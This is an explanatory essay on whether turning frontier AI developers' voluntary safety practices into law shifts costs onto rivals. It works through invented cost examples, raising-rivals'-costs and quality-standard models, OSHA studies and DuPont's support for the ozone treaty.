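# When AI developers' voluntary safety practices become law: who bears the cost

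## The argument that codifying existing practice shifts costs to rivals

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Laws call them frontier developers and define them by the computing power used to train their models, and sometimes also by revenue. They include Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta; and Microsoft. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of companies under California's law on frontier AI at about five to eight. Before California passed that law in 2025, American developers mostly followed safety rules they had set for themselves.

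Some developers now ask governments to codify some of their voluntary safety practices, making them legal duties. Critics say the law would cost these developers almost nothing because they already do what it would require, while competitors that have not adopted the practices would pay the full price. Whether the critics are right depends on what counts as a cost, and even if they are right, that does not settle whether the law is a good one.

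### What developers already do

The practices are mostly testing and publishing. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, reports that OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing that summer, partly because an unreleased model called Astra posed "critical" cybersecurity risks by the standards of the company's own framework. Developers also publish system cards, which describe a particular model's capabilities and limits.

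Voluntary commitments are public pledges that no regulator can directly enforce. Companies made them at the White House in July 2023, at the AI summit in Seoul, and again at the White House in September 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a survey of weak points in AI governance, credits the leading labs with spending more on safety than any law required. It also rates voluntary commitments as the weakest in design of the arrangements it examined, partly because companies can revise them on their own.

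The argument over making voluntary safety practices compulsory resumed in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a federal law with risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside the labs and limits on the speed of development. The essay also lists first steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily towards these rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Regulatory capture means regulation shaped to serve some or all of the regulated firms instead of the public. When OpenAI endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill to protect young users of social media, Techdirt's *OpenAI’s KOSA Endorsement Is Regulatory Capture With A Smiley Face* (2026)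 likewise accused that company of building a "regulatory moat".

### The argument in steps

The purest version has nothing to do with AI. The economics blog Cafe Hayek reprints a passage from a 1995 book by Frank Machovec about large firms that already pay for child care at the workplace. Such firms, Machovec argues, will tend to back a federal rule that makes child care compulsory. The rule leaves their own costs where they were and raises the costs of newcomers who would prefer not to provide it. With safety testing in place of child care, the argument runs:

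1. A firm already follows a safety practice and pays for it.
2. A law makes the practice compulsory for its competitors too.
3. The firm's spending hardly changes, so its added cost is near zero.
4. Competitors that did not follow the practice must now pay for all of it.
5. The firm gains, because its competitors have become costlier to run, slower to release products or less likely to enter the market at all.

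Here, the proposer is the firm that asks for the rule, and a laggard is a competitor that does not yet follow the practice, for whatever reason. A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more, which economists call raising rivals' costs. A rule is a cost shift if its burden falls mainly on the proposer's rivals because the proposer already complies.

Supporters of codification supply the evidence for step 1. Anthropic (2025), endorsing the California law, wrote that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier developers already followed. Brookings likewise describes much of the law as codifying what major companies "already claim to follow". But these statements also weaken step 4. If most large developers already do these things, few are left to bear the cost of catching up, and a critic has to identify which ones would.

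In November, Sacks made a slightly different complaint, about "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small companies cannot. His argument is about scale, because the same bill is a larger share of a start-up's revenue than of a large lab's. It would hold even if no firm had followed the practice before the law came in. The codification argument applies even between two firms of the same size, so long as one has adopted the practice and the other has not.

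Replies to the argument about company size often don't address the argument about existing practice. According to Kahn, Amodei usually answers the charge of regulatory capture by saying that Anthropic favours rules that slow down frontier companies and exempt smaller ones based on revenue, training cost or a model's capability. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, adds that Anthropic proposed an early version of California's exemption for companies with less than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. Such exemptions are a good answer to the concern about smaller companies, but they don't help a large competitor that has not adopted the practice, because it is above the threshold and still bears the full cost of complying.

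### Counting the added cost

Step 3 turns on the words "added cost", which need a definition:

**Added cost = what the firm spends or gives up under the rule − what it would have spent or given up without the rule**

The second term is what the firm would have gone on to spend if the law had never passed. It is easy to confuse with what the firm spent last year, but nobody can look it up in the accounts. The definition covers money a firm fails to earn as well as money it pays out.

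In an invented example, a full programme of safety testing and reporting costs 40 million dollars a year. Firm A already runs the full programme, while Firm B spends 5 million on a thin one. A law that A asked for then requires the full programme from both, and each must spend another 3 million on lawyers and paperwork. Each firm now spends 43 million, so the law adds 3 million to A's costs and 38 million to B's. On these figures the critics are right, because B's added cost is more than twelve times A's.

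The figure of 3, however, is right only if A would have kept spending 40 indefinitely. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that A would have cut its spending to 20 under pressure of money or time. Its expected spending without the law is then 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20 = 34, and its added cost is 43 − 34 = 9. The extra 6 is the value of the option to relax, which is the freedom to weaken or drop a voluntary practice later. A binding law can take away that freedom, which is valuable to a firm even if it never meant to use it.

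It is plausible that a firm would relax its voluntary practices. Lawfare reports that Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, arguing that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A law's wording determines how much of the option to relax it removes. If the law requires firms to follow a published framework but lets them rewrite it at will, they keep most of that option and the 6 shrinks towards zero.

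A may also lose an advantage. Suppose customers pay A an extra 10 million a year because it is safer than B. Once the law brings B up to the same standard, A can no longer charge extra for safety and loses that 10 million, bringing its total to 19 million.

| Millions of dollars a year (invented figures) | Firm A, the proposer | Firm B, the laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Programme cost without the law | 40 | 5 |
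| Programme cost under the law | 40 | 40 |
| Legal overhead | 3 | 3 |
| **Added cost, simple count** | **3** | **38** |
| Lost option to relax | 6 | not counted |
| Lost safety premium | 10 | none |
| **Added cost, corrected** | **19** | **38** |

The figure of 19 is rough because it assumes that A would have kept its premium after cutting its programme to 20. That is possible, since A would still have spent four times as much as B. If A would instead have lost the whole premium, the total is 16.

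Amodei thinks there is such a premium, at least in recruitment. In his November essay, he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, that other companies took an interest in the practice once candidates told them so, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. His preceding essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), describes the aim as making safety something AI companies compete on. A firm that competes on safety and then asks for a law requiring the same of its rivals is asking to give up part of its advantage. This evidence for the premium is a chief executive's account of his own company's appeal, and he gives no figure for the effect.

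Lawfare describes the opposite case, in which a company that invests more in safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose investors. The premium is then negative. If A was losing 10 a year to B because it was slower, and the law makes B equally slow, A gets the 10 back. Its total cost is 3 + 6 − 10 = −1, so it comes out slightly ahead even without counting the damage to B.

The cost to A is therefore "almost nothing" only if A would have kept up the practice anyway and earned nothing extra from it. The law must also match what A actually does. Brookings' phrase was "claim to follow", and the law will cost a firm more than overhead if its practice falls short of its published policy. The overhead must also be small even when it includes the risk of fines.

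The figure of 38 for B's added cost assumes that B would have kept spending 5 indefinitely without the law. If Amodei is right that firms copy one another's good practices, B might have adopted the full programme anyway. A 30 per cent chance of that raises B's expected spending without the law to 15.5 and lowers its added cost to 27.5.

B still pays twice what A pays on the corrected figures in the table, so none of this refutes the critics. But A now has to gain more from the law for it to be worth asking for. If the law adds 3 to A's costs, a small gain in sales at B's expense is enough. If it adds 19, A must gain more than six times as much before it profits from the law, and step 5 can no longer be taken for granted.

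### The same endorsement on another reading

The law's proposers argue instead that careful firms bear a cost that careless ones avoid. Careless firms can then charge less or move faster, and careful firms eventually have to lower their own standards. Anthropic argued that without the California law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes much the same argument without a product to sell, saying that rivals can undercut a company's safety spending and that this erodes voluntary commitments over time. On this view, the law raises the minimum standard for every firm because the harm it prevents is worth the cost.

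A legal safety minimum does not necessarily hurt rivals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a formal model of two firms in which such a minimum can leave both better off, though a weak one can backfire.

In the invented example, A spends $35 million a year more than B on testing before the law and the same amount as B afterwards. A critic sees the law as imposing $35 million in costs on A's competitor, while A's own staff see it as removing the same $35 million disadvantage, which A had carried for behaving well. Closing the gap benefits A whether it wants to hurt B or to stop B from undercutting it, so A would endorse the law with either motive.

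That makes the endorsement weak evidence about motive. Suppose an observer thinks the two motives are equally likely, and a firm with either motive would endorse such a law nine times in ten. After learning that A has endorsed it, the observer still has reason to think the two motives equally likely.

In the cost count, the option to relax was worth 6 to A, and losing it was a loss. But A may want the law to bind both firms if it fears that B's low spending will one day force it to cut its own programme. A would give up the 6, and in return B could no longer force that cut. Surrendering the option therefore does not prove a proposer's good faith, only that it expects something worth more in exchange, which could be safety or market share.

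### Motive, burden and merit

Much of the dispute conflates three questions: what the proposer wants, whom the rule burdens, and whether the rule is worth having. Answering one does not necessarily answer the others.

The best-known account of motive is the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", which the economist Bruce Yandle devised and the investor Marc Andreessen applied to AI in 2023. In Andreessen's version, as Fortune (2023) recounts it, Baptists wanted a ban on alcohol because they believed it did harm, and bootleggers wanted one because they would grow rich on illegal sales. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to state regulation, adds that the alliance "need not be cynical", since people in an industry may share the campaigners' worries. It argues that compliance costs still fall hardest on small firms and newcomers, even when those worries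 are sincere.

This seems right, and it implies that neither a pure motive nor a selfish one changes B's burden. The burden depends on the text of the rule and on what each firm was doing before, both of which can be inspected directly, unlike a chief executive's intentions.

A rule can be good even if it burdens some firms more than others. Kahn grants that large restaurant chains probably find food safety rules easier to meet than small restaurants do, but points out that the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison with AI is limited, because food poisoning is familiar and measurable, while much of the harm that AI laws aim to prevent has not yet happened.

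The word "capture" tends to obscure the difference between burdening rivals and harming the public. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, defines regulatory capture as industry co-opting regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. By that definition, a critic has to show that the public loses, as well as that the costs fall unevenly. Reason's *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market* fairly advises scepticism when an incumbent calls for regulation, but it goes wrong in concluding from this that Amodei's proposals would harm innovation, security and consumers. Scepticism is a reason to check the rule closely, but the claim of harm needs separate evidence.

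In the invented example, the law uses up $47 million a year in real resources, $9 million from A and $38 million from B. A's lost premium isn't counted, because A's customers keep the $10 million that A no longer collects. The law is worth having if it prevents $100 million of harm a year, but not if it prevents only $10 million, whether A lobbied for it purely to injure B or sincerely believed in it. A critic who shows that the cost falls mostly on B therefore still has to estimate how much harm the law prevents.

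## What economic models predict when one firm already meets the rule

Step 5 of the argument is the prediction that the proposer will profit because a law has raised its competitors' costs. Economists have modelled this kind of effect since the early 1980s, with conflicting results. In some models, a firm that already meets a rule gains when the rule becomes compulsory, while in others it loses, and a competitor that did not yet meet the rule can even gain. The result depends largely on whether compliance adds to the cost of every unit sold or is a single fixed cost, and on whether customers already pay extra for the safer product.

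### Raising rivals' costs

The standard treatment is *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman 1983), a short antitrust paper. It argues that a predatory firm does better by raising its rivals' costs than by predatory pricing, in which it sells at a loss until they close and then charges more to recover the money. Raising rivals' costs works even if the rivals stay in business, because firms with higher costs soon cut their output, and the predator can then raise its price or take more of the market. The predator also doesn't have to lose money first. One of the paper's examples is a compulsory product standard, which "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator".

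One model has a dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. When the fringe's costs go up, it supplies less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. Raising the fringe's costs therefore pays if the price rises by more than the dominant firm's own average cost. How far the price rises depends on the buyers. If they would buy the same amount at any price, it rises by the full increase in the fringe's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit). If they would leave at the slightest increase, the price doesn't move and the strategy fails, even if the dominant firm can comply cheaply.

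Maloney and McCormick (1982) had reached a related result a year earlier in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*. Price tends to follow marginal cost, the cost of the last unit produced, while profit depends on average cost, so a rule can make firms richer if it raises marginal cost by more than average cost. Suppose a rule adds 2 dollars to the cost of the last unit but only 1 dollar to the average, and the price rises by 1.50. The typical firm then earns 50 cents more on each unit it sells. The effect is stronger for a firm that can comply cheaply when others can't, because the price may rise by more than its costs.

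A rule that raises rivals' costs does not necessarily harm the public. Salop and Scheffman treated whether the strategy pays, whether it injures rivals and whether it harms consumers as separate questions. Their 1986 working paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies*, which a journal published the next year, gave a more general model in which regulation is one of several ways to raise costs. In one constructed example, the small firms' costs go up but the market price falls from 5 to 4.7, because those firms have become more responsive to price and the dominant firm has less room to overcharge. Total welfare can also rise if production moves from a high-cost firm to a low-cost one.

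### Two firms, worked through

The usual model for two large firms, like Firm A and Firm B in the earlier example, is Cournot competition. Each firm chooses how much to produce based on what it expects the other to produce, and the price falls as their combined output grows. Let the price be a − b × (total output), where a is the highest price any buyer would pay and b is how much each additional unit lowers the price. The proposer makes q units at a cost of c each, and its rival makes r units at a cost of d each.

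The proposer's profit is q × (a − bq − br − c). It stops expanding when one more unit would add nothing to profit, which happens when a − 2bq − br − c = 0. The rival stops when a − 2br − bq − d = 0. Solving the two conditions together gives

q = (a − 2c + d) / 3b

price = (a + c + d) / 3

The proposer's margin on each unit is the price minus c, or (a − 2c + d) / 3. Multiplying the margin by the output gives

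**profit = (a − 2 × own cost + rival's cost)² / 9b**

As long as both firms stay in the market, the proposer gains whenever its own unit cost rises by less than half as much as its rival's. This is because a rise in its own cost lowers its margin by twice as much as an equal rise in the rival's cost increases it. If the rival's unit cost rises by 3 dollars, the price rises by 1 dollar, which the proposer keeps. If the proposer's own unit cost rises by 3 dollars, the price again rises by only 1 dollar, and the proposer absorbs the other 2.

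The table sets a and b at 1 and starts both firms with zero costs.

| | No rule | Rule adds 0.10 to the laggard's unit cost only | Rule adds 0.10 to the laggard's and 0.05 to the proposer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's profit | 0.111 | 0.134 | 0.111 |
| Laggard's profit | 0.111 | 0.071 | 0.080 |
| Price to buyers | 0.333 | 0.367 | 0.383 |

In the middle column, the result matches the critics' argument. The proposer's profit rises by about a fifth, while the laggard's falls by more than a third. Buyers also lose because they pay more and buy less. The net loss across the two firms and buyers is just under 0.04, before counting any harm the rule prevents.

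The last column shows the break-even point, and the corrected figures of 19 million dollars for Firm A and 38 million for Firm B happen to match it exactly. If these were all unit costs, spread over equal sales, A would gain nothing from the law it asked for. Using the simple count of 3 million against 38 million, A would gain comfortably.

Frontier AI has more than two firms. If several compliant firms face the same small cost increase, the break-even share is still one half with a single laggard, but it rises to two thirds with two laggards and three quarters with three. Each compliant firm also gains less than in the two-firm case. With five firms, one of them a laggard whose unit cost rises by 0.10, profit at each of the other four rises from 0.028 to 0.034. That gain is a quarter of what the lone proposer made in the two-firm case, and three of the four firms receive it without having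 lobbied.

### Fixed costs work only through entry and exit

The costs considered so far have been per unit. Suppose instead that the rule requires the laggard to write an annual report, which costs the same however much the laggard sells. This lowers the laggard's profit, but it doesn't enter either of the two conditions that determined output, because producing one more unit costs the same as before. The laggard therefore produces the same amount, the price stays at 0.333, and the proposer still earns 0.111.

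A fixed cost changes competition only if it is large enough to drive the laggard out or keep a newcomer from entering. In the example, the laggard stays, and the proposer gains nothing, until the cost exceeds the laggard's entire profit of 0.111. Above that, the laggard leaves, and the proposer, now alone in the market, charges 0.50 and more than doubles its profit to 0.25. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that Salop and Scheffman's early work and most of what followed dealt with variable costs. The best-known results therefore don't carry over directly to fixed costs such as paperwork.

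Most of the practices that the AI laws codify have a fixed cost. Writing a safety framework, testing a model before release and paying an auditor cost about the same whether the model answers a million requests or a billion. Firm B's 38 million dollars would be under 8 per cent of revenue for a company right at California's 500-million-dollar threshold. That might deter a newcomer, which is close to Sacks's complaint about scale, but it would hardly drive out a company as large as Meta. A fixed cost could still hurt a large laggard in two ways that the simple model leaves out. It may take money from research, and a testing period may delay a release and lose sales.

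When a new standard can force firms out of the market, a firm that already meets it may still be the one that leaves. *Regulatory Standards Can Lead to Predation* (Lutz, 2005) models a domestic and a foreign firm that choose a level of quality, pay a fixed cost for it and then compete on price. The foreign firm starts out selling the better product, even though the same quality costs it one and a half times as much as it costs the domestic firm. The government then sets a minimum at about half the foreign firm's existing quality. The domestic firm can't make money as the lower-quality seller at that minimum, so it switches to a product better than either firm sold before. The foreign firm can then no longer make a profit at any permitted quality, and it leaves. The domestic firm survives because it can raise quality at lower cost, even though the foreign firm met the standard before it was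 set.

### When firms influence how strict the rule will be

So far the rule has arrived from outside. A firm that finds a cheap way to comply, however, also changes how strict a rule a sensible government would choose. Puller (2006), in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards*, models this for pollution. Among the article's examples is Whirlpool, which invested in more efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency rules. The game has four moves:

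1. The regulator announces a standard that every firm will have to meet, such as a cut in emissions per unit. Buyers don't care about the standard, but the public benefits.
2. Each firm decides how much to spend on research that makes compliance cheaper.
3. The regulator looks at the results and resets the standard at whatever level is now best for society.
4. The firms learn their final costs and compete for customers.

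A regulator that could commit to its first standard would skip the third move. Puller thinks most regulators can't, because they have little power to bind themselves or their successors.

A firm that expects the third move has two opposing incentives. Better technology can lead the regulator to tighten the standard, which raises the firm's own costs and gives it a reason to hold back research. Puller calls this the ratchet effect. But the tighter standard also raises competitors' costs, and a firm that benefits from this has a reason to do more research. This is the "raise rivals cost" effect. A monopolist has no rivals, so only the ratchet effect applies to it.

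Puller then gives a numerical example. Demand is the same as in the table above, and the two firms again engage in Cournot competition. If x is the share of the harm that the standard removes and I is the amount of innovation, a firm's unit cost is 0.15x + 0.09x² − 0.25xI. Without a standard, each unit causes 0.4 of harm. Research costs 0.4I². The last column below compares each outcome with the best one a planner could achieve by choosing both the standard and the research.

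| | Final standard | Innovation | Share of possible welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, regulator commits | 0.90 | 0.12 | 98% |
| Monopoly, no commitment | 0.77 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Two firms, regulator commits | 0.98 | 0.10 | 100% |
| Two firms, no commitment | 0.97 | 0.08 | 99% |

If the regulator cannot commit to a standard in advance, a monopolist does no research and the regulator sets a weaker standard. With two firms, the lack of commitment does almost no harm, because neither firm can safely avoid research. If one did, the other could innovate, which would lead the regulator to set a stricter standard and leave the firm that had not innovated with the higher costs.

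In this model, a motive that critics treat as a vice does the public some good but doesn't help the firms much. With Puller's parameters, each of the two firms earns a profit of about 0.067, compared with 0.111 under no regulation. The firms start out identical and do equal research, so neither gains an advantage, but both still pay for their research.

To model a firm that finds compliance harder, Puller holds the first firm's compliance cost parameter at 0.25 and raises the second firm's in steps from 0.25 to 0.90. While the gap is small, the regulator relaxes the standard to keep the market competitive, which leaves the stronger firm with almost no reason to do more research. From about 0.6 to 0.8, the stronger firm innovates heavily, the regulator sets a very high standard in response, and the weaker firm leaves the market. Buyers and the public still gain in this range because the surviving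 firm's technology is much cheaper and cleaner. Above about 0.8, the regulator does best by not regulating, and both firms keep polluting and earn good profits. A proposer's advantage can therefore weaken a rule, strengthen it or prevent it, depending on the size of the advantage.

The strategic motive also depends on a firm keeping its technology from its rival. In the two-firm case, innovation is 0.08 when none of a firm's research benefits its rival, 0.04 when 40 per cent spills over, and zero when 80 per cent does. Welfare falls only slightly over that range, from 0.265 to 0.258.

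These figures come from one set of equations, and Puller warns that the results are sensitive to that choice. The article illustrates the motive with DuPont and Unocal but doesn't test the model statistically. Under a pollution tax, however, both incentives reverse, because better technology leads the regulator to lower the tax. A firm then has a reason to innovate, to lower its own tax, and a reason to hold back, to avoid lowering its rivals' tax.

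### Models in which the careful firm loses

In Puller's model, buyers don't care whether a product meets the standard. If they did, and some would pay more for a better product, the firm that already exceeds the standard could lose that premium.

*Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models two sellers who each choose a quality, pay a fixed cost for it and then set prices. They choose different qualities because similar products would force them to compete harder on price. A minimum standard set between the two qualities forces the lower-quality seller to improve its product. The higher-quality seller also raises its quality to keep its product different, but it can't restore the whole gap. Prices fall relative to quality, and every buyer is better off.

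The sellers' profits move in the opposite direction from what the codification argument predicts. Garella's *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (2003) summarises Ronnen's theorems: the high-quality seller's profit falls, and the low-quality seller's profit rises if the standard isn't too high. The low-quality seller was already free to raise its quality, but it gains from the legal requirement because the high-quality seller responds by raising its own quality further, which leaves the low-quality seller more room in the market. Crampes and Hollander's *Duopoly and quality standards* (1995) assumes instead that higher quality raises the cost of every unit, and the high-quality seller's profit still falls.

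Under Lutz's formulas for the same kind of market, if two firms have equal costs and a standard raises the lower quality by about a quarter, the better firm's profit falls by roughly 8 per cent and the laggard's by about 6 per cent. A standard would have to be milder than this to help the laggard. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998) likewise finds that such a rule raises total welfare but lowers the industry's combined profit.

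These results also depend on the models' assumptions. In Garella's model, buyers also have favourite brands, and a standard set between the two firms' qualities leads the better firm to lower its quality. As the weaker firm improves, the better firm sells to fewer customers and earns less from improving its own product. Average quality can fall. Applied to AI, this would mean that a legal minimum leads the careful developer to cut back its own safety programme, the opposite of what Anthropic predicted. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, assumes that firms compete on quantity instead of price and finds that a mild standard lowers total welfare.

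If standards hurt the firm with the better product, that firm is better off with a weak one. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell (2000) show how it might get one in *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming*. When the leader can commit to a quality level before the regulator acts, the regulator sets a weaker standard than it otherwise would, and welfare falls. They warn in particular about long delays between a law and the detailed standards it calls for, since these give the leader time to move first.

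Critics of AI codification often assume that the proposer wants a rule too heavy for its rivals. The danger here is a rule too light for everyone, because the legislature took the leader's existing practice as its benchmark. To support the first complaint, a critic needs to find a laggard with large added costs, while the second requires evidence that legislators would have passed a stricter rule if the leader hadn't already adopted its practice.

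### Overcompliance as a signal

Governments often don't know what compliance costs, and a firm can inform them by complying early. Denicolò (2008) models this in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*. Two firms can each use a dirty technology or a more expensive clean one, which one firm is better at using than the other. Both firms know whether the extra cost is high or low. The government doesn't, and it is initially pessimistic enough to leave the industry alone. In the first period, the better firm can adopt the clean technology voluntarily. The government sees this, revises its estimate of the cost, and decides whether to make the technology compulsory in the second period.

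In Denicolò's model, the better firm can persuade the government that compliance is cheap only by taking an action that costs it money. An announcement is not enough, because the firm would say the same thing if compliance were expensive. It would still gain from regulation in that case, because its rival would suffer more.

The Cournot formula shows how the signal can work. With a and b at 1 again, suppose the clean technology adds either 0.05 or 0.10 to the better firm's unit cost, and 0.15 more than that to the laggard's. Adopting it alone for one period costs the better firm 0.021 in profit if the technology is cheap and 0.040 if it is expensive. A law in the next period would then raise its profit by 0.023 in the cheap case and 0.011 in the expensive one. Early adoption is therefore profitable only if the technology is cheap, so the government can infer from it that compliance is cheap.

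That reliability disappears if the law lasts long enough. If the second period is four times as long as the first, the firm in the expensive case would give up 0.040 to gain about 0.046, so pretending is worthwhile. Denicolò finds that firms may then overcomply even when a tougher rule would be bad for society. Overcompliance brings on a strict rule in this model, whereas it heads one off in the model by Lutz and colleagues. Denicolò points out that overcompliance has often come before the law was tightened, which fits signalling but also fits failed attempts to prevent a stricter law.

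The more an AI developer gives up to follow a safety practice, the stronger the evidence that the practice is affordable. A developer that holds back a profitable model while testing it gives legislators some evidence that testing is affordable. Publishing a framework is much weaker evidence because it costs little, and an endorsement is weaker still because it costs almost nothing.

### Tests on American workplace rules

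Economists have tried to test these predictions, mostly with data from American safety and pollution rules of the 1970s and 1980s. The best-known dispute is over the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cotton dust standard, which took effect in 1980 to protect textile workers' lungs. Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995) describe the two main studies in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*. Maloney and McCormick followed the share prices of fourteen textile firms over twelve months and found unusually high returns, as their theory predicted. Hughes, Magat and Ricks studied daily prices around seventeen events in the making of the rule and concluded that the market value of cotton firms fell by about 23 per cent.

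Two studies of the same rule disagree on whether the firms gained or lost. Feroz and colleagues instead used company accounts from 1974 to 1991. They found that surviving firms became more efficient after the rule and that large firms did better than small ones, while the number of firms fell steadily. This is compatible with a cost shift, but survivors usually look efficient next to firms that have closed, and textile makers also faced more foreign competition in those years.

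Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, address existing practice more directly. They distinguish a rule's direct effect, the firm's own compliance cost, from its indirect effect, the advantage the firm gains from its rivals' costs. They suggest that unionised firms may have had higher safety levels before regulation, and that OSHA then forced non-union competitors to match them. The argument about codifying AI developers' voluntary practices is the same, with safety frameworks in place of union contracts. Using wages and profits in American manufacturing from 1974 to 1978, they conclude that large, unionised firms in the north and midwest gained at the expense of small, non-union firms in the south and west.

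The study can't isolate the effect of existing practice, however, because inspectors also enforced the rules more heavily against small and non-union firms, and large firms could spread the cost of complying over more output. Bartel and Thomas used fines as a stand-in for the cost of complying with OSHA's rules because better figures were scarce. They also concede that their claim of predation is incomplete, since they didn't test whether the rules' benefits to society exceeded the costs.

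### How well the assumptions fit AI developers

California's law covers so few companies that each is large enough to affect the others' prices, as all the two-firm models assume. It is harder to tell whether a model of quantity competition or price competition fits better. Developers commit to computing capacity well before they sell it, much as Cournot's firms choose their output, but they also set prices and sell products that differ in quality, as Ronnen's firms do.

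The unit-cost assumption doesn't fit testing and reporting well, because their costs are mostly fixed. But some safety measures add a cost to every use, such as a filter that checks each request before the model answers it. The effects of a law requiring such measures would be much closer to the Cournot result than those of a law requiring a published framework, even if the total cost were the same.

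Whether customers will pay for safety probably depends on the kind of harm. Laws on frontier AI are mainly concerned with disasters, such as a model helping someone build a weapon, and most of the victims would be strangers to the developer and its customers. A business choosing a model has little reason to pay extra to protect them, so Puller's assumption that buyers are indifferent seems about right for these harms. The same business has a strong reason to pay for a model that doesn't leak its data. A developer could therefore gain if its weapons tests became law but lose if its data protection did. Amodei's account, in which responsible practices attract customers, doesn't distinguish between these kinds of harm.

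Puller's model assumes a regulator who knows every firm's costs and the value of the harm prevented. No AI legislator has this information, so Denicolò's uninformed government is more realistic in this respect. Spillovers probably weaken the strategic motive in AI, since developers publish their frameworks and Amodei reports that other companies have adopted Anthropic's practices. However, a laggard may be able to copy a published framework long before it has the staff and tools to run the tests.

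Every model here also assumes that the rule binds all competitors. If a law adds 0.02 to the proposer's unit cost but nothing to a foreign rival's because the rival is beyond its reach, the proposer's profit under the Cournot formula falls from 0.111 to 0.102. A developer whose strongest rival is abroad can therefore earn less under a law that does little more than codify its existing practices.

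## DuPont, Unocal and Amazon: firms that sought rules they already met

Outside AI, several companies have backed rules that would cost their rivals more than themselves. The chemical company DuPont supported worldwide limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The oil company Unocal helped California write a standard for cleaner petrol, and Amazon campaigned for a federal minimum wage of 15 dollars an hour. Puller offers DuPont and Unocal as examples of firms that may have innovated partly to raise their rivals' costs, but neither is a clear case of a firm seeking to turn its existing practice into law. DuPont did not yet meet the rule it supported, and Unocal gained mostly from royalties. Amazon comes closest, because it already paid the wage it wanted to make law.

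### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) to cool refrigerators, blow foam and propel aerosol sprays. DuPont, which sold them as Freon, had more than half of American production capacity in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying high-altitude ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light.

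DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed that they posed a significant threat to health or the environment. Meanwhile, it asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for better science. A spokesman warned that the industries involved contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people.

DuPont lost the argument over aerosols. Johnson Wax and other consumer brands began dropping CFC sprays in 1975, and the federal government then banned most of them. European governments did not follow, so producers such as ICI in Britain went on selling CFCs for sprays while American producers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market. The fall in demand left American producers with too much capacity, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

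In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the controls to other uses, and DuPont helped to organise an industry alliance against the plan. The pressure soon faded. New reports from the National Academy of Sciences put the likely ozone loss at 2 to 4 per cent instead of 10 to 15, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to issue new rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. The substitutes it had found were either too expensive to compete with CFCs that were still legal or too toxic.

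DuPont changed its position in 1986. British scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, and in June two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reassessed the evidence in light of rising CFC production. In almost every scenario they tested, continued growth caused significant ozone loss. They concluded that production should not increase further, and in September the company publicly backed international limits.

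DuPont was still the world's dominant CFC producer at that point, so it did not already meet the rule it was asking for, but it had a head start on replacements. Its request was also fairly modest, since it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA and environmental groups wanted to eliminate ozone-depleting chemicals within a decade. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty governments signed in September 1987, required a 50 per cent cut in production by 2000. DuPont supported it, partly because the likely alternative was a stricter American law.

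Rivals' main cost was developing substitutes, each of which took hundreds of millions of dollars. Puller reports that DuPont alone spent more than 400 million dollars and that smaller producers were far behind. The figure comes from a 1993 newspaper article, so it probably includes considerable spending after the treaty and overstates the lead DuPont had when it changed sides.

The reward for that investment could be large. The substitutes were projected to sell for five to ten times the price of the two main CFCs. At five times the price, a producer could sell 80 per cent less and still take in as much money. Refrigerator makers had little reason to resist, because the coolant was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. But nobody would pay so much more while CFCs were freely available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting CFCs.

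Maxwell and Briscoe describe DuPont and the other large chemical companies as joint winners from the treaty, and name small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers. When governments revised the treaty in London in 1990, they created a fund to help developing countries make the change, but they didn't oblige the large companies to license their technology. The result looks more like Salop and Scheffman's dominant firm and its fringe than a contest between two large firms, except that several large firms gained together.

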